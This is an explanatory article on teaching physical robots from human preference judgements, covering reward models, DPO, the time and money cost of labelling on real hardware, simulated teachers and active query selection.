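# Teaching physical robots from human judgements: what evaluation costs, and whether cheaper signals can replace it

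## How does a robot learn from human judgements?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. In robotics, the training changes the policy, the program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The robot attempts a task, and a recorded attempt is called a rollout. A number called the reward scores what the robot did, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward measures what people want, a policy that gets more reward does the job better.

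Engineers often write that reward by hand as a formula, which is harder than it sounds. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of opening a door. If the robot earns reward only when the door stands open, a beginner policy that never opens it scores zero every time and has almost nothing to learn from. The engineer can add partial credit for the angle of the door and for getting close to the handle, but must then combine several aims into one number, and the policy may earn the credit in ways nobody intended.

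The problem is worse on a physical robot, which often has only camera images. In a simulator, a program can simply look up the door's angle. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, call engineering a reward from images notoriously hard. Their example is setting a table, where a good reward would cover where the cutlery ends up, how gently the robot handles the plates, whether it ever points a knife at somebody, and how long the task takes. The intent is everything the person wants from the behaviour, including how the robot does the task as well as the result, and very little of it is easy to compute from pixels.

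People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it. So instead of writing the reward by hand, researchers can show people what the robot did, ask them to judge it, and learn the reward from their answers.

### The training loop

The modern version of this idea comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly for small problems in which the reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-coded features. The 2017 method used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and it needed no hand-coded features. It works like this:

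1. The current policy attempts the task, and the system records the rollouts. At the start the policy is random, so these are mostly flailing.
2. The system cuts out short clips, one to two seconds long, and shows a person two of them. A request of this kind is a query.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The stored answer is a preference label.
4. Supervised learning fits a reward model to all the labels so far. This is a network that takes in what the robot sensed and did at each moment and puts out a score.
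5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of that predicted reward as it can.
6. The changed policy produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

Step 5 saves human effort because the reward model scores every moment of every rollout, including those no person watched. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience.

Repeating the cycle also matters. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all the labels at the start and training only on those, but this worked badly. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. In the video game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies.

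### From choices to a reward

Fitting the reward model requires a link between scores and choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Add up the predicted reward over every step of clip A to get $R_A$, and do the same for clip B. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

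Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The training loss for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{the clip the person chose})$$

Suppose the summed rewards are 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers A. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which raises the score of the chosen clip and lowers the other. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip the person didn't choose, so a surprising choice (0.73) changes the scores nearly three times as much as an expected one (0.27).

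The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. The labels therefore don't determine the reward's absolute level, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to an average of zero. Tired people make mistakes even when the gap is large, but the formula treats such mistakes as almost impossible. To allow for them, the researchers assumed that people answer at random one time in ten. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and limits the loss that a single careless answer can produce.

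A deeper objection is that the sum of rewards can fail to predict which clip people prefer. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a task that gives reward only at the goal, and two clips that both fall short of it. Both sums are zero, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip. But if the robot moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other, people will prefer the first. The paper's alternative scores each action by its regret, which is how much worse it is than the best action available. The 2017 results hint at the same preference for progress. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy trained on their answers beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's real score. So a reward model fitted to human choices probably learns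 to reward some progress even if the formula doesn't account for it, and this helped in Enduro.

### What each form of judgement tells the robot

Pairwise comparison is one of several kinds of feedback a person can give a robot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each kind as a choice from a set of things the person could have done, and that set differs from one kind to another. The robot can infer that the chosen option leads to behaviour with a higher reward than the alternatives.

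The simplest judgement is whether a rollout succeeded or failed, which gives one bit per rollout. That bit can in principle cover everything the person cares about, but it doesn't show which moment caused the result, and on a long task a weak policy may produce only failures. A rating, say from 1 to 10, also records how well the robot did. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) train on ratings with a squared-error loss, which moves the summed reward of a clip towards its rating. But Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On simulated robots, comparisons also worked much better even when a program supplied perfect scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict them.

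For the other forms, Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world in which a robot must reach a goal near a rug. If a person is shown two paths to the goal, one of them across the rug, and chooses the path that goes around it, that choice rules out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good. It doesn't narrow down the value of the goal, because both paths end there.

In a correction, the person changes what the robot is doing, for instance by pushing its arm aside partway through a movement. The robot compares the corrected path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. In the grid world, this again gives information about the rug but not about the goal, since every corrected path still ends at the goal. A person who hits the stop button is likewise indicating that standing still from that moment on is better than what the robot would have done next.

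A demonstration, in which the person performs the whole task, rules out the most possibilities about what the person wants. The alternatives are all the paths the person could have shown, including those that miss the goal and those that clip the edge of the rug, so one example gives evidence about every part of the task. But this inference assumes that the person could have shown any of those paths. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that demonstrations are often poor, because remote control is awkward and a robot may have many joints to manage. The robot then treats a clumsy wobble as a deliberate choice.

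The ranking depends on how much feedback the robot gets. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many reward functions remain possible after each kind of feedback, assuming the feedback is error-free. With five items of each kind, demonstrations left the fewest, because one demonstration contains a choice at every step, while a comparison, a correction or a stop adds a single constraint. With unlimited data, comparisons left the fewest, because they can rank any two rollouts, including pairs of bad ones that no expert would demonstrate. Assuming perfect feedback makes demonstrations in particular look better than they are, for the reason Bıyık gives.

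### Training the policy on preferences directly

The loop has two learning stages, first a reward model and then a policy that maximises it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that for language models the first stage is unnecessary. Developers usually train a policy to maximise reward while staying close to a reference policy, the version they started from, and a constant β sets how strongly it is held there. For that problem there is an exact formula for the best policy given any reward. Turned round, it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

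$$r(s, a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \text{a term that depends only on } s$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Substituting the expression above into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the last term, because both options start from the same situation, and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, and the policy serves as its own reward model. This method is called DPO.

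One complication with robots is that a clip contains many actions, whereas a language model's whole answer can count as one. Hejna and colleagues add up the log-probabilities over the steps of each clip, which their regret model justifies. On simulated manipulation tasks, their method matched earlier reinforcement learning methods without using reinforcement learning.

Pairs are also hard to collect on a robot. A language model can answer the same prompt twice, but a robot that has knocked over a cup cannot easily return to the moment before. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) emphasise this problem in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, and their method does without pairs. A person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into difficulty. The person's actions count as desirable and the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable,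 and the robot learns from these single labels through a variant of the loss. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) compared paired and single-label methods on real cloth folding, with 60 wanted and 60 unwanted demonstrations for each folding style. Their best method used single labels, and it learned the preferred style from fewer examples than ordinary training on the wanted demonstrations alone.

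The most serious problem is that the loss constrains only the ratio between two options. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred action and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted preference is 0.80. If the preferred action instead falls to a twenty-fifth of its old probability and the rejected one to a hundredth, the prediction and the loss are the same, but the policy now almost always takes some other action.

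This happens on real robots. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to pack cosmetics. They paired each error with a correction, which an operator demonstrated after rewinding the robot to just before the error and restoring the scene. After one round of training with plain DPO, the robot succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 5% from unfamiliar starting positions. Their own version adds a penalty when the probability of either action drifts far from the reference, and also trains the robot to imitate the preferred action. With this version, one round gave success rates of 94% and 91%. After three rounds, the robot succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts on four tasks, including inserting a USB plug.

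### From simulation to hardware

Christiano and colleagues tested their method only in simulated robotics and Atari games. With 700 human answers per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. On the Atari games, it used 5,500 answers per game and the results were more mixed. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, although nobody had a formula for a good backflip, with 900 queries that took a person less than an hour to answer.

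They also used what later work calls a simulated teacher, a script that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a person. On most of the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the script's to equally useful. On one task they were more useful, because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stayed upright. A simulated teacher makes experiments cheap, but it needs a known reward function, and people are asked for judgements because there isn't one.

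The 2017 method depends on an assumption stated in the paper, that "agent-environment interactions are often radically cheaper than human interaction." This is true in a simulator, where a computer can generate frames far faster than real time. One of the Enduro experiments used about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames, or roughly 3,000 frames for each human answer. A physical arm has to collect its experience in real time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards.

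Using real robots therefore changes the algorithm as well as the cost. The 2017 experiments used on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's rollouts and need fresh ones after each update. Torne and colleagues judge this type of method too wasteful for real robots. They instead use off-policy training, which can keep learning from old rollouts, and they collect new ones in batches between rounds of labelling. The simulated robots also began with random behaviour, while the real ones trained by Wu, Xia and Moletta and their colleagues all began with a policy that had already learned the task from demonstrations and used human judgements to refine it.

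## Why is judging a real robot slow and expensive?

A person can choose the better of two short clips in a few seconds, but with a physical robot, somebody has to produce the clips first. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) taught a robot arm to follow a person's preferences on three tasks, such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edge to avoid crushing the contents. They report that collecting 200 preference rankings for one task takes about a day. If that means eight working hours, each ranking took 144 seconds. In the 2017 backflip experiment, which used a simulated robot, a person answered 900 queries in under an hour, or less than four seconds per query.

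The figure of 200 a day is approximate. It is probably a rate rather than a count from one particular day, since the researchers labelled at most 100 rankings by hand for any task. They don't say how the day was divided, but other projects describe the work in more detail.

### What goes into one label

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) set up a network of evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, to find out which of several policies works best. For each comparison, an evaluator arranges objects in front of the robot, writes an instruction, and runs one policy until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The evaluator puts the scene back as it was and runs a second policy, then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better one and writes down why.

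When a person compares two policies on a real robot, the judgement is probably the quickest part. The robot moves in real time, and a failing policy can take the longest because it may keep trying until the time limit. Resetting the scene between the two runs also takes care, because if a cup starts closer to the gripper the second time, the second policy may win for that reason alone.

Somebody also has to stop the robot from damaging itself or its surroundings. Before a new policy joins the RoboArena pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it in several scenes, ready to intervene. Robots still break, and the paper's acknowledgements mention a colleague who helped repair one. Collisions in a simulator do no physical damage. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a simulated robot can solve a door-closing task by slamming its arm into the door. Doing the same on hardware would risk expensive repairs.

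Deciding is quick and cheap by comparison. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, paid online workers 50 cents to answer 12 questions in about two minutes, or about ten seconds and four cents per answer. But these questions were easy. Workers saw two situations the robot had been in and chose the one closer to the goal. To judge how carefully a robot handled a plate, a person has to watch both rollouts, which takes as long as the rollouts did unless the person speeds up the video or saw them live.

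Some of the answers are wrong, and catching them costs money. In a simulated experiment by Balsells and colleagues, four of each worker's 12 questions had known answers, and the researchers threw out the work of 12 of the 78 people for failing their quality requirements. Only eight questions in each set produced new labels, which raises the price of a label from four cents to about six. Errors can also be reduced by asking several people the same question. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Using three people triples the cost of judging, but the robot doesn't have to move again, because all three can watch the same recording.

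Recordings also make it possible to get more than one label from each rollout. Twenty rollouts of the same task form 190 different pairs. But the answers overlap: someone who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Twenty rollouts have $20!$ possible orders, and since a choice between two options carries at most one bit, all 190 answers together can carry no more than

$$\log_2(20!) \approx 61 \text{ bits}$$

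if the person is consistent. So reuse stretches the robot's time, but only so far, and it does nothing to show people behaviour that the robot hasn't yet tried.

### Why robots can't copy the language-model recipe

Developers of language models also train on human comparisons as standard practice. A language model writes two answers in seconds, many copies can run at once, and a person anywhere can read the results.

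A robot arm makes one attempt at a time. A laboratory can buy more arms, but each one needs its own space, objects and maintenance, and someone to reset it. Training from human judgements has had much less impact on camera-guided robots than on language models, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the amount of feedback required.

Simulation would be faster, and it works well for some tasks. But Tian and colleagues note that accurate simulators are often impractical for objects that bend and squash, such as a bag of crisps. Atreya and colleagues add that performance in simulation sometimes differs from real-world performance. What people care about in these tasks, such as whether the crisps break, also tends to depend on the details of contact that are hardest to simulate.

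### Why feedback on later steps has to wait

Many tasks have steps that must be done in order, and people can only judge what the robot has done so far. Hejna and Sadigh describe this problem in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. A person can't say where the robot should move a block until the robot has learned to grasp it, because every query before then shows only slightly different failed grasps.

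Suppose a robot grasps the block in one attempt out of twenty. Getting two rollouts that show it moving the block takes about 40 attempts, and if each attempt and reset takes a minute, one comparison takes 40 minutes. Longer tasks are worse, because a robot that completes each step half the time will reach the fourth step in only one attempt out of eight.

The labels therefore have to come in rounds. People judge the grasping, the robot trains on their answers and produces new rollouts, and people then judge what it does with the block. An operator could place the block in the gripper by hand to reach the later step sooner, but this is another, more fiddly reset.

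Demonstrations shorten the wait before people can judge how a robot does a task. Tian and colleagues gave their robot 100 demonstrations of each task before asking for any rankings. It could then pick up the cup, though often with its gripper touching the inside, so people could start judging immediately. Someone has to operate the robot for each demonstration, however, so some of the human work moves to an earlier stage.

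### Simulated teachers and the 125-day drawer

These delays make some published query counts look very different. Hejna and Sadigh report that PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from preferences, needed 25,000 queries to learn to open a drawer. At 200 a day, this would take

$$\frac{25{,}000}{200} = 125 \text{ days}$$

of work on one drawer. They put the number for some other tasks as high as 50,000, which would be 250 days.

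The calculation is rough because the two kinds of query differ. Each PEBBLE query compares two short clips, while each ranking by Tian and colleagues appears to cover three videos, and a long rollout can supply many clips. At the backflip pace of four seconds per answer, a person could make all 25,000 decisions in about 28 hours. Comparing that with 125 days gives some idea of how much of the time is due to the robot.

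A simulated teacher answered PEBBLE's queries, so nobody spent either amount of time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing preference-learning algorithms, and explain that relying on real people is prohibitive when algorithms must be tested quickly. They instead scripted teachers with various human-like flaws and measured how well each algorithm performed despite them.

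*RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from unreliable labels, describes three of these teachers:

- The oracle adds up the true reward over each clip and always prefers the higher total.
- The equal teacher calls the clips equal if the totals are close. In the paper's experiments, "close" means a gap smaller than 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length.
- The mistake teacher works like the oracle but flips its answer at random at a fixed rate.

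The mistake teacher is more realistic than the oracle, but it is as likely to prefer a dropped cup to a safely placed one as it is to mix up two nearly identical clips. People make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, which algorithms may ask about especially often. When Hejna and Sadigh replaced the scripted teacher with real users, many of the queries showed clips that looked identical to the users. They had to add a "skip" button, mix in more randomly chosen queries and train the policy for longer between sessions. In a small test with four users, performance fell when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than about 75% of the time.

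Using a script in place of a person also hides the effort of judging. The script answers instantly, so a study that reports only the number of queries counts a question about a saved video the same as one that needs two new rollouts. Even in simulation, one experienced user of Hejna and Sadigh's system needed between 22 minutes and an hour per task to finish answering, with four policies training in parallel. That total includes time spent waiting for the computer to train, which the researchers couldn't separate from the time spent answering.

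The script can also read the exact position of every object, whereas a person watching a video may not be able to see whether the gripper touched the inside of the cup. Results from simulated teachers are still useful for comparing two algorithms under the same conditions, but they are weak evidence of how many hours either would take on a real robot.

### What the dollar estimates cover

In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced human judges with AI models. They estimated that human labels cost $1,000 to $2,000 per task and the AI models $80 to $124, and reported a saving of more than 92% in annotation costs.

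Wang and colleagues estimate that human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000, based on 20,000 labels at 5 to 10 cents each, which they assume is the going rate for online workers. That rate is reasonable for the decision itself and close to what Balsells and colleagues paid, but the estimate excludes robot time, resets and supervision. Wang and colleagues could leave these out because their robots trained in simulation and only moved to a real arm afterwards. They also didn't pay anyone for 20,000 labels, since the "human" performance in their comparison comes from a simulated teacher.

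On a real robot, the costs missing from the estimate would be larger than the estimate itself. Collecting 20,000 labels at 200 a day takes 100 days. One operator working eight hours a day at 15 dollars an hour, the rate implied by Balsells and colleagues' payments, would cost 12,000 dollars. A trained robot operator probably earns more, and the robot and its repairs would be extra.

### Organising the work better

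One way to save time is to let the person and the robot work without waiting for each other. In the system of Balsells and colleagues, the robot practises continuously and sends its experience to a web page, where online workers answer questions about it whenever they like. Their answers train a model that estimates how close any situation is to the goal. The robot uses this model to choose its next target, a situation that looks closer to the goal and that it can probably reach. Wherever it ends up, it treats its movements as an example of how to get there. A wrong answer may therefore send the robot somewhere useless for a while, but it still learns how to reach that place.

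The researchers tried this on two real robots. A small wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room in eight hours, with 453 labels from 40 people. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a surface in one hour, with 200 labels from 22 people. At ten seconds per label, the wheeled robot needed about 75 minutes of human judgement and the arm about 33 minutes. The labels didn't need to come from experts, since the method also worked in simulation with labels from ordinary online workers.

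Collecting 200 labels for the arm took an hour, whereas Tian and colleagues report a day for the same number. The main reason is that Balsells and colleagues got rid of most of the resets. Their robot practises going to the goal and then back to the start, so each trip sets up the next. On the pushing task, a person had to nudge the object out of a corner about once every 30 minutes.

This depends on the task. A robot can push a bowl back to where it came from, but it can't restore a crushed bag of crisps. The labels also record only which situation is closer to the goal, not how gently the robot got there. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations, and the researchers list unsafe exploration among the method's limitations. So the experiment shows that remote judging can be very cheap when the task is reversible and only the end position matters, but it is much less clear that the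 approach would work for setting a table.

Atreya and colleagues instead spread the physical work over more people. Their evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons between seven policies. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The pairwise comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with a fixed list of 17 tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Evaluators don't know which policies they are running, and for each comparison they carry out, they get one for a policy of their own.

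Sharing the evaluation among seven universities doesn't reduce the work per comparison. Atreya and colleagues say that each participant does about as much work as they would in testing their own policy at home, but gains a much wider variety of scenes. Ranking policies is also a more modest aim than training one. Ranking seven policies mostly means estimating seven numbers, whereas a reward model has to score any behaviour the robot might produce. The universities together made 612 comparisons, about a fortieth of the number PEBBLE used for its drawer task.

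RoboArena also shows how much of this effort can go to waste on the wrong task. Its ranking formula treats each policy as succeeding or failing independently on a task of a given difficulty. If policy A succeeds with probability $q_A$ and policy B with probability $q_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ succeeds and } B \text{ fails}) = q_A(1 - q_B)$$

On an easy task, where A succeeds 95% of the time and B 90%, both get the same result in 86% of comparisons. A alone succeeds in 9.5% and B alone in 4.5%, so the operator needs about seven comparisons to see one difference in outcome. On a harder task, with success rates of 60% and 30%, both get the same result in only 46% of comparisons, so the operator needs about two. Each comparison takes the operator the same amount of work on either task.

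Human judges can capture some of the information that a success label would miss. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Because rollouts are slow and expensive, it makes sense to ask evaluators for more than whether each one worked.

### When labelling is the bottleneck

Synthetic labels may therefore save little time if an operator already stands beside the robot to reset it and keep it safe. That operator has seen the rollout and can press "success" or "failure" in a second or two. In the method of Xia and colleagues, the operator doesn't even need to do that, because taking over from the robot serves as the label. With a synthetic label, the robot would still have to make the attempt and someone would still have to pick up the cup.

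The objection is right for many current experiments, but not when nobody needs to be present. The table compares two cases using invented but plausible times of 40 seconds for a rollout, 20 for a reset and 10 for a decision.

| Seconds of human time per comparison | Operator beside the robot | Robot resets itself, remote judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising two rollouts | 80 | 0 |
| Resetting twice | 40 | 0 |
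| Watching the recordings | 0 (seen live) | 80 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **130** | **90** |
| **Saved by an automatic judge** | **10 (8%)** | **90 (100%)** |

A free and perfect automatic judge saves only 8% of the human time when an operator is present, but all of it when the robot resets itself. One person could then look after many robots.

Labelling is also the bottleneck when the rollouts already exist. A laboratory with thousands of stored recordings has already paid for the robot time, and the only remaining cost is paying people to watch the recordings. Labelling is also the bottleneck when training in simulation, where rollouts cost almost nothing. It can be the bottleneck even with an operator present if the judgement is slow, as when a person has to replay a long video to find the moment a task went wrong, or rate several qualities separately.

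When robot time costs more than labels, using fewer labels can raise the total cost. In simulation, Balsells and colleagues varied how often people gave feedback. With less frequent feedback, the robot needed fewer labels in total but took longer to start succeeding. On a real robot, this would save four cents for each label avoided but require running the hardware for longer.

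## Can the robot ask fewer and better questions?

If a robot's reward model already predicts that a person dislikes dropped cups, asking the person to compare a dropped cup with a safely placed one uses two rollouts and adds almost no information. Active querying is meant to avoid such comparisons. The system tracks which reward functions are still plausible and picks the comparison expected to best distinguish between them.

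### Choosing pairs that separate the hypotheses

Most early work on active querying assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-coded features, such as the rollout's speed and its clearance from obstacles:

$$R = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{clearance}$$

The system has to infer the unknown weights from the person's answers. It stores a large sample of possible sets of weights. After each answer, it multiplies the plausibility of each set by the probability of that answer under the Bradley-Terry model with those weights, then rescales the plausibilities to sum to one.

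Suppose the system starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the person mostly wants speed or that they mostly want clearance. It shows them a fast rollout A that passes close to a laptop and a slow rollout B that stays well away from it. The person would prefer A with probability 0.9 under the speed hypothesis and 0.1 under the clearance hypothesis. If they pick A, the probability of the speed hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

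Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, introduced a rule for choosing such pairs, called volume removal. Before the rescaling, each answer takes some plausibility away from every candidate that didn't fully predict it. The rule looks for the pair that removes the most in total, even if the person gives the less helpful of the two answers:

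$$\max_{Q} \; \min_{q \in \{A, B\}} \big( 1 - \text{average over } w \text{ of } P(q \mid Q, w) \big)$$

Here $Q$ is the pair and $q$ is the answer. The system computed new rollouts to fit the rule instead of choosing from a fixed set. In a driving simulator, it learned the reward faster than methods that didn't actively choose their questions or didn't compute new rollouts.

The computation was slow, though. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured between 79 and 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks, while the person waited. They reduced this to about four to six seconds per question by choosing ten questions at a time. The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near-copies, so their best method starts with the top 200 of 500,000 random pairs. It finds the two most similar, discards the lower-scoring one, and repeats until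 ten remain. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, later picked the batch with determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items.

The disadvantage of a batch is that the robot can't use the answer to the first question to choose the other nine. On a simple test problem, choosing questions in batches required more questions than choosing them one at a time, but fewer than choosing them at random. Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions, and found that 70 were enough to produce sensible driving in a simulator. Nobody in that study answered randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how many questions the selection saved.

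### Why an uncertain answer is not enough

Volume removal has a serious flaw. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that it gives the highest possible score to showing the person the same rollout twice.

In the example above, both hypotheses give each of two identical rollouts a 0.5 chance of being chosen. Any answer therefore halves the plausibility of both hypotheses, which counts as removing half of the total. After rescaling, both hypotheses are back at 0.5 and the system has learned nothing. The useful pair, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, also removes half of the total, so the rule gives the useful and useless questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on some other pair before reaching the useless optimum.

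Nearly identical pairs are also hard to compare. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference.

The 2019 paper replaces volume removal with information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights, in bits:

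$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \text{average over } w \text{ of } H(q \mid w, Q)$$

$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The first term in the information gain is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's weights exactly, and it is large when the person would find the choice difficult. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

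For the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average chance of A is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis the person is fairly sure of the answer, so the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. The table compares this pair with three others.

| Pair shown | Chance of A if speed matters | Chance of A if clearance matters | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty with the weights known | Information gain |
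|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nearly identical | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Different, hypotheses disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Different, hypotheses agree | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A system that looked only for the least predictable answer would rate the first three pairs equally, although the third is worth about 18 times as much as the second. Choosing questions that are easy to answer isn't enough either. In the last row, the person can answer confidently, but both hypotheses already predicted the answer.

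Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 watching a physical Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, these questions also included fewer pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

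These results compare two active methods, information gain and volume removal, and only the simulations also include random questions. There, scripted users gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Much of the improvement in ease may therefore come from avoiding the nearly identical pairs that volume removal seeks out and random choice rarely produces. Still, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard for preference learning.

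### Demonstrations first, then questions until they stop paying

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so learning from comparisons alone is slow even when the questions are well chosen. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed starting with demonstrations instead. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) developed the full method, called DemPref. The system first gives more probability to reward weights under which the demonstrations score well, then asks comparison questions to refine its estimate.

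It's better to collect demonstrations before asking questions, because the system can use them to choose better questions, while a demonstration gives the same information whenever the person provides it. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. But on the simulated Fetch arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because poor demonstrations led the system to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

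The user study had 15 participants, six of whom had experience in robotics. They wanted a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each person trained the robot in two ways:

- With demonstrations only, they steered the arm through the task five times using a keyboard.
- With DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions.

The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward, and participants watched three real rollouts from each version. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future training. Both differences were statistically significant. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block.

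But participants didn't find DemPref easier to use. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds while the computer generated each question, which comes to 11 minutes over the 15 questions. The study chose its questions by volume removal, although the paper later recommends information gain. Nobody answered randomly chosen questions, so the study supports adding comparisons to a demonstration but doesn't test whether choosing them carefully made any difference.

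DemPref also includes a rule for when to stop. Each question has a cost $c(Q)$, which could stand for the person's time or the difficulty of the question. The system asks the question with the largest value of information gain minus cost, and stops when even that is negative:

$$\max_Q \, \big[ I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \big] < 0$$

If a question must provide more than 0.1 bits of information to be asked, the system would ask about the pair that provides 0.53 bits and would stop if the best remaining pair provided only 0.03. On a physical robot, this threshold could be higher to account for the two rollouts and the resets, so the robot would stop asking earlier than in a simulator.

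Minutes and bits are hard to put on the same scale. Bıyık and colleagues set how much a question's time counts against it by tuning on 100 simulated users, and didn't test the rule on people. Their proof that the rule is optimal covers only questions fixed in advance. But an early answer can show which question to ask next, so a question may be worth asking even if its own answer doesn't justify the time. For a similar reason, the 2021 paper omits the 2019 paper's guarantee that always choosing the best next question comes close to the best overall plan.

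### Disagreement between neural networks

Reward models that are weighted sums of hand-picked features are often too simple. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a reward model of this type kept improving with more answers, while the error rate of a linear (weighted-sum) model never fell below 10%.

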